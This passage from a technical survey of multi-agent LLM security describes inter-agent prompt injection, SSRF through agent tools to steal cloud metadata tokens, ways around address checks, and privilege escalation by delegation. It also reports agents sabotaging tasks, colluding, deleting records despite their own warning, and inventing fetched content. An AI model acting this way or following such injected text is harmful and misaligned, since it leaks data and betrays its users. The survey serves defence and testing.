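| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Splitting the work made three of the four models more vulnerable, Sonnet 4.6 much more so. In the logs, the file-handling agent saved the session data, returned control, and later received a separate request to upload the file. By then it no longer had the context showing that the file contained credentials, which may be one reason vulnerability increased. GPT-5.2 became less vulnerable, largely because of malfunctions. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on the GPT crews, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed.

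In a second attack, hostile web pages led two agents to delegate to each other until the run crashed. This attack requires multiple agents, since a single agent cannot delegate. With ordinary prompts, it crashed every run on Sonnet 4.5, 83% of runs on GPT-5.2 and 58% on GPT-5.4. It crashed none on Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned that the request looked like manipulation.

### Requests from other agents

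Part of the danger may be that models obey another agent more readily than a user or a document. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from July 2025 or earlier, in agents that could use a terminal. They delivered the same malicious program in a user's prompt, in a retrieved document, or in a request from another agent that had read the document. The attack succeeded on 17 models through the prompt, 15 through the document and all 18 through the other agent's request.

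Every model that had resisted the document complied when a fellow agent made the request, which fits Triedman and colleagues' account of laundering. But only three models remained at that point, because most had already failed the easier tests. The totals count a model as defeated whether the attack worked occasionally or every time. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 31% for injections passed between agents and 19% for direct injections in a six-agent system. The attacks themselves also differed, so the sender may not explain the gap.

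*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) set the level of trust between agents at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how much they disclosed beyond what the task required. This excess disclosure rose with each increase in trust, and some occurred even at the lowest level, with no attacker involved.

Lowering trust in all claims would make agents worse at working together. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) more usefully separates three things: how readily an agent accepts a claim, what accepting it authorises, and how quickly that permission can be withdrawn. In the hostile file example, an orchestrator could accept a report that the file is unreadable without the report authorising it to run anything.

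### When the attacker controls an agent

Triedman and colleagues assume that every agent is honest. Kavathekar and colleagues' benchmark, TAMAS, also covers agents that an attacker has corrupted by changing their instructions. It has no separate category for false status reports, but it shows how well different team structures contain a corrupted agent. The figures below are averages over ten models on AutoGen, with 50 attacks of each type per model.

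| Attack | Magentic-One | Round-robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| User's request falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the task | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

An orchestrator made little difference to sabotage by a single agent, which worked nearly half the time in all three structures. Collusion looks rare partly because of how it was scored. In several cases, one colluding agent did its part but the other failed, which lowered the score. Kavathekar and colleagues also saw an agent delete all of a school's quiz records after flagging the request as possibly malicious, so an agent can fail to act on even its own warning.

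The benchmark includes 100 harmless tasks and scores each system by the harmonic mean of safety and task performance, which stays low if either is low. With GPT-4o, Magentic-One scored 50, Swarm 38 and the round-robin team 33. Most of Magentic-One's lead came from completing 79% of the harmless tasks, compared with 44% for Swarm and 49% for round-robin. On safety alone, Magentic-One and Swarm were less than three points apart. CrewAI's central manager scored slightly higher than all three, at 55.

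### Newer models and stricter prompts

Newer models resist explicit planted instructions much better. Wang and Mannby found that such instructions failed everywhere they tried them, while forged records containing no instructions often worked. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), injections against undefended multi-agent systems succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The injections came from AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, not from adaptive attackers.

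A false status report falls between a command and a forged record, because it describes a problem and implies a solution. None of these studies repeated Triedman and colleagues' attack on current models, so they don't show how far its success rate has fallen. The closest evidence is the planted forum fix, which still worked in more than half of the seven-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Malla and Siby also tried stricter prompts that told every agent to ignore third-party directions in web content. Against the false forum fix, these prompts reduced the attack's success rate to zero for Sonnet 4.6 in both the single-agent and crew designs, and for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 when one agent worked alone. The crews running on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 still leaked, and the prompts barely changed the result for the GPT-5.2 crew. CrewAI's reasoning mode, which makes an agent write a plan first,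 did not help, and sometimes the plan reinforced the false fix. Malla and Siby did not measure how the stricter prompts affected harmless tasks, and an agent told to ignore third-party directions may well ignore a genuine fix.

### Fixing the plan across agents

An orchestrator's written plan does not by itself limit what the system does, because it is usually just text for the model to read, and no software checks that the agents follow it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found early termination in 56 (38.1%) of the traces it examined. In one, the first search failed and the agent gave an answer anyway, skipping the other five steps.

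CaMeL follows the pattern that *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls plan-then-execute, but it enforces its plan only for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in every agent does not make a multi-agent system safe.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database agent retrieves the records, one of which contains a planted instruction. The orchestrator's planning model never receives the records, so its plan is unaffected. But the plan puts the summary in the message that tells a notification agent what to do. The notification agent treats the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request. It then writes a plan that also emails the data to the attacker, so the data leaks even though each agent follows its own plan.

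Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general, assuming that an agent can use the result of one call in its request to another agent, as almost any useful orchestrator can. Under this assumption, if even one tool returns untrusted text, some ordinary user request will put that text into another agent's instructions. The proof does not establish how common such requests are.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can refer to by name but cannot see. The software that runs the plans rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the job applicant example, the notification agent would be told to send a summary to a colleague, but its planning model would never read the summary.

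The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

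Protecting each agent separately accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The remaining 0.2% still matters in a busy system. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data theft through orchestrators, calculates that an attack that succeeds 1 time in 500 could leak sensitive data from a company of 100 people within five days.

Both defenses make agents substantially worse at normal work. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the failures occurred when a result required a step that the fixed plan did not include. Sometimes a subordinate agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program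 continued without adjusting for the change.

For GPT-5.5, the defence reduced performance and stopped no additional attacks in the benchmark. Using it with a strong model is therefore justified only if it stops attacks that the benchmark does not include.

Multi-CaMeL also requires a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. CrewAI's manager structure is close to this, but a Swarm team whose specialists hand off to each other is not. Untrusted data can still affect which of the steps already in the plan are run. A false error report could not add a step that runs code, but if the planning model had written "if the file cannot be read, run it" into the program, the report could trigger that step.

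## Server-side request forgery through an agent's tools

An attacker who has diverted an agent is limited to what its tools can reach. A tool that fetches web pages often reaches more than its developer intended because it sends requests from inside the company's network. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits this access.

The weakness is much older than AI agents. Many websites fetch an address for a visitor, for example to preview a link. GCVE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software flaws, covers servers that retrieve an address they receive from elsewhere without making sure the request goes to the expected destination. The entry lists 6,723 known vulnerabilities.

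### What the server can reach

Suppose the company behind the investment assistant runs a staff website at a private address that works only inside its own network. A customer's browser can't reach the site, but the assistant's page reader runs on a server inside the network. If the customer persuades the assistant to open the page, the site receives a request from another machine on the network and answers it. Internal websites sometimes have no login, because their developers assumed that only colleagues could connect.

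A server can also send requests to itself. Databases and control panels often accept connections only from programs on the same machine. This normally keeps outsiders away, but a page reader running on that machine can connect to these services.

The most valuable destination is usually the cloud metadata service. Cloud providers run this service at a fixed address that programs on a rented virtual machine can reach and the public internet cannot. It gives programs details about the machine, including an access token for the machine's service account, which is the identity the machine uses to access other cloud services. Developers therefore don't have to store a password on the machine. The metadata service doesn't require a password because it accepts a request from the machine as proof of identity. If an attacker gets one of the agent's tools to make the request, the tool's result will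 contain the token as ordinary text. The damage the attacker can then do depends on the account's permissions.

Some providers have made the token harder to get. Unit 42 notes that Google's service answers only requests that carry a special header. A page reader that accepts only an address can't normally add one, but a code interpreter can, and Unit 42 used one in its attack on the token. Amazon's newer service requires a program to obtain a session token first, which a simple page fetch can't do, but its older service, IMDSv1, answers plain requests. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes a flaw in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, a document converter for agents, that exposes Amazon credentials on machines still using IMDSv1.

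### Three tools that send requests

A page reader is the obvious route for server-side request forgery because the model supplies the address in its tool call. Unit 42's reader had unrestricted network access, so a customer could use it to open a known server on the internal network or search for others. The customer needed no special instruction to reach the right agent, because the request mentioned a news website and the orchestrator passed it to the news agent as usual.

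SSRF is easier to overlook in document-retrieval tools, which search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A loader first fetches each document and splits it up. If the tool accepts a new address while the agent is running, the model can point the loader at an internal server and read the contents as search results. File converters can have the same problem. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gives the example of Markdownify, whose tool for converting web pages to Markdown had an SSRF flaw (CVE-2025-5276).

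A code interpreter has no address field to check. The model writes a program, and the program opens its own connections.

Fixing one of these tools therefore doesn't protect the others. An address check added to the page reader doesn't cover the document loader, which fetches with different code, or the interpreter, which never calls the check. Software around the agent can also make requests. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. It points out that an agent's connecting software fetches several addresses supplied by the server while arranging a login. A malicious server could supply internal addresses.

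### CVE-2026-2286 in CrewAI

Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found an SSRF flaw in CrewAI's retrieval tools, along with three other flaws involving code execution and file access. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws between researchers and vendors, explains in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) that the tools did not properly validate addresses provided at run time. An attacker who could influence the agent could therefore retrieve content from internal and cloud services.

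| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | CERT/CC notifies CrewAI |
| 26 March | The flaws become public |
| 30 March | CERT/CC publishes its first note, with no complete patch available |
| 7 April | CrewAI 1.14.0 adds address checks to the retrieval tools |
| 20 May | CrewAI states that current releases fix all four flaws |
| 26 June | CrewAI 1.15.1 closes a way around the address checks |
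| 13 July | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists that bypass as CVE-2026-62240 |
| 19 August | CrewAI 1.15.17 tightens the checks again |

In the first note, CrewAI's planned changes all concerned the code interpreter, so none would have repaired a retrieval tool. Most of CERT/CC's advice to users also concerned the interpreter. CrewAI fixed the request forgery flaw in the retrieval tools, which casts doubt on the claim in SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* that all four flaws depended on the interpreter. A developer who removed the interpreter in March but kept the retrieval tools probably remained exposed.

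By May, according to its statement, CrewAI had built a central check into its main retrieval tool and more than 20 others to block private, internal and cloud metadata addresses. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package, versions [,1.14.0)* (2026) likewise lists 1.14.0 as the first fixed version. CERT/CC added CrewAI's statement to its note but left the original advice above it, so the note contains both a warning that no complete patch exists and a claim that current releases fix everything.

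Developers can turn the checks off with a single setting. Its name refers to unsafe paths, but CrewAI's statement introduces it alongside the checks on both file paths and web addresses, so it appears to remove the SSRF protection as well. A developer who turns it on to let an agent open a file in an unusual folder may not realise this.

An attacker could also bypass the check. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-62240 Detail* (2026), it looked up the address once, compared the result with a list of forbidden destinations, and then returned the original address for the tool to fetch. The website could then redirect the tool to an unchecked internal address, or the domain name's owner could change where it pointed between the check and the fetch, a technique called DNS rebinding. VulnCheck's *CrewAI < 1.15.1 SSRF Filter Bypass via HTTP Redirect in Scrape Tools* credits George Chen with discovering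 the vulnerability and rates its severity 8.3 out of 10.

Version 1.15.1 replaced the direct fetches in the loaders with a function that validates redirects, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-62240*. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) mentions only redirects for that release. The August release, 1.15.17, ties the check to every redirect and to the IP address the tool connects to, which is the standard remedy for rebinding. NVD treats 1.15.1 as the fixed version, but the later entry suggests that some gap remained until August, so 1.15.17 is the safer minimum. Two weeks before 1.15.17, CrewAI added a tool for reading arbitrary web addresses. Every such tool needs the same protection, and a central check helps only if the tool calls it.

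### Address checks and outbound network rules

A developer can tailor an address check to a particular tool. The investment assistant's stock price tool only needs to contact one source of prices, so its check can reject every other destination and log a clear reason. The check has to establish where the address leads. Unit 42 suggests checking the type, format, range and special characters of tool inputs, but a correctly written private address would pass all of those checks.

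An outbound network rule applies to the machine or container instead. It blocks connections to private addresses and the metadata service from any tool or program, including the code interpreter and the page reader. It would also have stopped both ways around CrewAI's check, provided it covered the internal destination, because a redirect and a rebinding both end in a connection to a blocked address. Unit 42 recommends such rules for containers that run code, but for the attack through the page reader it lists only firmer prompts, content filters and input checks. Applying the same rule to the page reader would be an obvious improvement.

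SentinelOne suggests sending CrewAI's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that blocks requests to internal destinations. However, a program written by the agent can bypass the proxy unless the network blocks every other way out. A firewall elsewhere cannot stop requests that the agent's machine sends to itself, because they never cross the network, so the developer has to keep sensitive services off that machine or isolate them from the agent.

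Some tools also need internal access. The investment assistant has to reach its portfolio database, and if all its tools share one container, a rule that allows the database tool to connect also allows the page reader and the interpreter to connect. Running the tools in separate containers lets the developer allow that connection for the database tool alone. The news agent needs most of the public web, so a short list of approved sites would make it nearly useless. For that agent, the practical rule is to allow public addresses and block internal ones.

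A developer should start with the network rule, because it still works when someone forgets a check, disables one or installs a new tool. The address check is worth adding for its precision and its logs.

### Confirming a request safely

A tester can check for SSRF without touching real systems by using a listener, a small program that waits for connections and records them. The tester puts the listener on an internal address in the isolated copy of the application, where it serves a harmless page containing a unique phrase. Before the test, the tester confirms that the machine running the tools can connect to the listener and that the customer's side of the system cannot.

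The tester then runs the attacks, labeling each run uniquely so that every recorded connection can be matched to one attempt. The tester also records which machine connected, which distinguishes the page reader's requests from the interpreter's if the two run in different containers. The tester replaces the metadata service with an imitation that returns a fake token. If that token appears in the agent's reply, the attack works from start to finish, and the test has shown this without exposing a real credential.

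A connection to the listener is strong evidence because a model cannot make it up. The agent's reply alone is much weaker evidence because a model can invent what it claims to have fetched, as Grok 2 did with a web page in Nguyen and Husain's test. If the listener records a connection but the reply lacks the unique phrase, the request went out but the fetched content never reached the attacker. That is less serious, although the request may have changed something on the internal server.

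A network error can also prove that the agent tried to make a request. A tool that tries to connect to a missing or unreachable machine gets a timeout or a failed lookup, which happens only if the model requested the action and the framework ran it. Grok 2's attempt on the cloud token ended in such an error. The tester should take the error from the tool's log, since a model can invent an error message as easily as a web page. The error doesn't show that the attack would have worked on the live system, where a firewall or a required header might have stopped it. If the log shows instead that an address check rejected the request, the agent made the request and the defence worked.

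### How common the flaw is

Surveys in 2026 looked for SSRF in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through MCP. Their results range from 7% to 37%, mainly because they count different things.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July and found SSRF on 29 (7.0%). The testing software called tools that accept web addresses and gave them the address of a metadata service or a server Padilla controlled. It treated SSRF as confirmed if the response contained cloud metadata or took at least five seconds longer than a comparison request. In one case, the response took 11.9 seconds and the comparison took 0.3 seconds.

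A delay is weaker evidence than a connection to a listener. A working metadata service usually answers in a fraction of a second, so a wait of 11.9 seconds may well mean that the server tried to connect and got no answer. Some of the 29 may also have been rejected on manual review. Padilla's results list 275 findings outside authentication, counting a server once for each type of flaw, but only 68 reportable vulnerabilities in total.

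The highest figure comes from the security company BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 public servers. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that 36.7% were "potentially vulnerable", while Forkast repeats the number but omits "potentially". *MCP-38* cites an industry estimate of up to 30% of tested servers. Potential flaws can far outnumber real ones. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities flagged by an AI system were exploitable. Their figure covers all types of flaw and comes from a different scanning method, so it can't be used to adjust BlueRock's, but it is a good reason to treat 36.7% as an upper estimate.

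*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities. Most of these involved command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, or remote code execution, rather than SSRF. This does not show that SSRF is rare in practice, because a flaw is recorded only if someone looks for it and reports it.

Padilla sent requests directly to the servers, without going through a model. In one July scan, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools without credentials. An attacker who finds SSRF on such a server doesn't need to persuade an agent, so a stricter prompt or a better-trained model wouldn't stop the attack. Where only a company's own agent can call the tool, the attacker also needs a successful prompt injection, so the rate for the complete attack would be lower than the survey figures.

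## Privilege escalation through tools, credentials and delegation

A page reader is risky because of its position on the network, and a database tool because of how much data its account can read. A customer can access other people's data through a tool that returns any record the model specifies, a credential with more access than the customer has, or a second agent with wider permissions.

### Tools that trust the model's input

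In broken object-level authorisation, a tool looks up any record number it receives without checking whether the record belongs to the person asking. Unit 42's investment assistant has this flaw, so a customer can retrieve someone else's transaction by giving its number.

A content filter can't detect the problem because the request differs from a legitimate one only in the number. The filter would need data on who is signed in and who owns the record, and a program with that information could do the permission check itself. An instruction in the agent's prompt to show customers only their own transactions has the same weakness, since the number alone doesn't identify the record's owner. The model could fetch the record to find out, but that would put the other customer's data in its context.

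SQL injection is possible when a tool builds a database command by inserting the model's text into it, because that text can contain commands of its own. In Unit 42's scenario, this exposes the transaction histories of all users. A filter may catch the hostile input because it looks unusual, but parameterised queries are a more reliable fix. They don't prevent broken object-level authorisation, because another user's record number is valid data. Testers therefore have to check for the two flaws separately.

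*Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) classifies 107 reports that outside researchers submitted to companies' bug bounty programmes. In 41.7% of confirmed cases, broken object level authorization let one user change another's data or act on it, and in 11.9% of cases an ordinary user gained an administrator's access. The sample contains only public reports about conventional software, so it doesn't show how common the flaw is in agents. However, the results suggest that a tester who only tries to read other users' records will miss much of the danger.

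### Credentials with more access than the user

Many tools connect to a database through one service account, whoever the user is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is permitted to access the database but the employee isn't, so the agent becomes a confused deputy if it opens the database for the employee. The database's own permission check doesn't prevent this, because it checks the agent's account.

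According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), agents often run on shared credentials, inherited permissions or access tied to whoever created them. This makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an agent's actions.

MCP servers have a related problem when they keep a login and reuse it for the next caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had no authorisation or reused it without checking who was calling. Not all of these are exploitable, since a server that runs on one person's laptop and accepts no outside connections has few other callers. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

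In February 2025, Google fixed a privilege escalation flaw in Dialogflow CX, its platform for building customer service chatbots. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), a developer who could edit an agent's webhooks (its calls to other services) could make them use the platform's own access token. This raised the developer's access from one agent to the whole project.

On Vertex AI, another Google platform, Unit 42 compromised a single "service agent", Google's term for an account that one of its services uses. The account's default permissions gave access to a customer's data and to restricted images and source code in Google's infrastructure. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how the platform uses accounts.

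### One edit permission, many agents

Agents can also share the environment where their code runs. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) describes a second flaw in Dialogflow CX. A developer with permission to edit one agent could add Python code to it through an ordinary feature called Code Blocks. Within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks ran in the same environment, and code from any of them could alter the software that served the rest. An attacker could then read customers' conversations and make the other agents ask for passwords. The owner's logs did not record the change.

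Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis knows of no attacks before the fix.

Varonis writes that an attacker could control every agent in the same project, but its technical explanation covers only agents with Code Blocks. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports more cautiously that an attacker could interfere with other chatbots in some cases. The attacker first needed the edit permission on one agent, which in practice means an insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. That permission gave access to an environment that many agents shared. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack did not touch the model, so training the model to resist injection would not have helped.

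### Getting a more powerful agent to act

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated privilege escalation through delegation in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software. Costello created a user account that could submit support tickets but not read other people's, and put hostile instructions in the description of one of its tickets. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent brought in a second one that could read and update records, which copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user an administrator's role and emailed records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests.

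Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation. This is a standard remedy for overly powerful shared accounts, but it didn't help in this case because the person was an administrator with permission to read and change all the records involved.

Three default settings made the attack possible. Agents published to the same channel joined the same team, other agents could discover them, and the available models supported this discovery. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

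AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval before agents change records or send emails. It also recommends grouping agents into teams by task, so that an agent that reads untrusted tickets cannot recruit one with broad powers. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but customers can make both changes without it. AppOmni's article shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate.

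*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on a version of AutoGen that broadcasts messages to every agent. In the example, a user installs a third-party search agent, unaware that its instructions tell it to have the front door unlocked. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart lock agent receives its message and opens the door. The attack also worked on standard AutoGen, and text planted in a search result could trigger it even when the search agent's own instructions were harmless. These were case studies, again with no reported success rates.

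*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that software be able to trace an agent's authority at every step back to a person who granted it. That would stop the smart lock agent, because nobody had authorised the search agent to open doors. It would not be enough for ServiceNow, where the authority traces back to a real administrator. The software would also need a record that the administrator had only asked for a ticket to be categorised.

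### A small test matrix

A tester can look for all three kinds of escalation with two users, two records and two agents. Suppose Ana and Ben are customers of the investment assistant, each with one portfolio record. The stock agent is allowed to use the portfolio tool. The news agent is not allowed to use it or to ask the stock agent to use it.

| Signed-in customer | Record requested | Through the stock agent | Through the news agent |
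|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana's | Allow | Deny |
| Ana | Ben's | Deny | Deny |
| Ben | Ana's | Deny | Deny |
| Ben | Ben's | Allow | Deny |

If Ana gets Ben's record through the stock agent, the tester should check the tool's log for the identity sent with the request. If it was Ana's, the tool failed to check who owned the record. If it was only a service account's, the tool could not identify the user, and the developer has to pass Ana's identity along before any ownership check can work.

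If Ana gets her own record through the news agent, nothing private has leaked, but an attacker could exploit the same path with a planted web page. Testers can tell from the log whether the news agent called the tool itself, in which case it has a permission it shouldn't, or got the stock agent to call it. It would be more worrying if the stock agent refused Ben's record when Ana asked directly but returned it when the news agent asked, because that would mean the system loses Ana's identity during delegation or stops checking it.

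The two "allow" cells confirm that the tool works at all. Given Kaur's results, the tester should run the matrix once for reading records and once for changing them, which makes 16 cells.

The best first step is to send the requests straight to the tool under a fixed login, without a model. An ordinary permission check returns the same result each time, so one attempt per cell is usually enough. The tester then repeats the matrix through the agents, with many runs per cell, to see whether each handoff preserves the user's identity. Every test has to specify who is signed in. The student record request that Nguyen and Husain scored as an attack doesn't, so it can't be placed in the matrix.

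This matrix would not flag the ServiceNow attack, because an administrator may open both records. To catch it, the tester must also consider what the user asked for. Ji and colleagues do this by defining privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. Their definition includes the ServiceNow case, but it would also count an unnecessary web search, and they acknowledge that the minimum is often unknown in advance.

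### Where the check belongs

A developer who gives an agent a refund tool must still decide which refunds it may make. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised. The audit did not cover AutoGen or CrewAI.

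A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and models differ greatly in how often they do. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests of 27 models, 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. One author wrote all the test cases, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. Still, a company that switches to a cheaper model could lose much of its protection even if it keeps the same prompt.

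Mellafe Zuvic built a check called ScopeGate that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each call with limits set by a person, such as a list of approved accounts, and refuses any call they don't cover. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that adapted to its refusals. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number, so checks in ordinary code need testing too. The model must not help write the limits, because an injection that altered the payment could then also alter the list of approved accounts.

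A check in the database protects every tool that uses it, provided each tool passes on the user's identity. A developer can also add checks to individual tools to apply rules that the database has no information about, such as a spending limit for one task.

### Permissions for a single call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that at each tool call, a system should establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that does much of this.

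Suppose an agent has a bill to pay. It submits the proposed payment and a declared purpose to a policy program. The program checks, among other things, that the policy allows payments for that purpose, that the agent has already looked up the balance, and that the recipient's details don't come solely from untrusted text. If every check passes, the program issues a signed token that is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies the token before the payment tool runs. The model supplies the declared purpose, which could be false, so the other checks have to hold even when it is.

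An agent that holds a token can pass some of its authority to another agent in the same session through a second token. The second token must allow the same action on the same resource, with no more uses, no later expiry and fewer further delegations than the first, so authority cannot grow as it passes down the chain. A news agent without a portfolio token has no portfolio authority to pass on, and a message from it gives the stock agent no additional rights.

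Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Fall in normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

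The researchers ran each condition once and did not test adaptive attackers. They wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' own tools and tasks, so a company whose users make less predictable requests would probably see more normal tasks fail. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it easier to attack.

Progent, which predates AGENTCAP, had the model write a policy for each task, sparing developers that work. In a comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the two systems allowed about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed 78% of normal tasks under AGENTCAP and 68% under Progent. The model's policies often blocked legitimate values that they didn't account for.

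Ji and colleagues' SEAgent tracks where information has travelled instead of issuing tokens. One of its rules blocks a sensitive change if unverified outside content led to it. SEAgent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, but the researchers measured normal performance on other benchmarks. They also left the rules out of their multi-agent performance tests, so it is unclear how much legitimate teamwork the rules would block. SEAgent's rule against escalation by delegation applies only when an agent in the chain is labelled unverified, and a company would probably label ServiceNow's built-in agents as trusted.

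### Harm from permitted actions

Some attacks on GPT-4o still got past AGENTCAP. In some of these, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its reply, which involves no tool call. In others, the policy did not protect the value the attacker changed, or did not mark that value's source as untrusted.

Labelling more sources as untrusted can block legitimate requests. Ji and colleagues describe a homeowner who asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's message substitutes a different ID, and the agent lets in the wrong person. The attack worked against CaMeL because it changed a value without changing the plan. AGENTCAP's check on where values come from could block the attack, but if the policy treats all messages as untrusted, it would also block the honest request. Asking the homeowner to confirm the ID would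 be safer than either outcome.

An agent can also repeat an action that the user approved only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 transfer that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost. The agent tries again, receives a new single-use token, and sends another $500. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes like this. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout.

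Xu and colleagues then tested whether existing permission systems would stop the repeat. Progent let through 11% of actions that were unauthorised from the start, but every repeat of an authorised one, because it kept no record that the approval had been used. AGENTCAP may have the same gap, because none of its conditions for issuing a token counts earlier tokens for the same payment. The researchers' own system, CapLease, ties each approval to a lasting record and allowed no duplicates. It works only if the bank recognises a retried payment by its reference number. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well. Both rely on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers mislabelled tools that change things as read-only, 97% of the unsafe test cases got through.

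Actions that are each harmless can also break a policy when combined. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on an openly available model and found that in 22 of 60 runs, its permitted actions together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that compared each action with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the actions together eliminated the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure they tested.

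They also prove that checking one run at a time cannot catch certain leaks. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday morning and the assistant offers Wednesday. In another, the Tuesday meeting is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers Thursday. The user's free times are the same in both runs and each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between the offers reveals something about the interview. A monitor that examines single runs and never raises a false alarm must approve both.

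A tester can look for this kind of leak by running the same request with two versions of the calendar that differ only in the private reason. Because a model's answers vary at random, the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often the agent offers each time slot.

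## Unsafe code execution and sandbox failures

A code interpreter is the hardest tool to write permissions for. A developer can limit which accounts a refund tool accepts and how much it refunds, but an interpreter takes a whole program, which can do anything the machine allows. Developers therefore depend on the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, to contain any damage.

### Why agents run code

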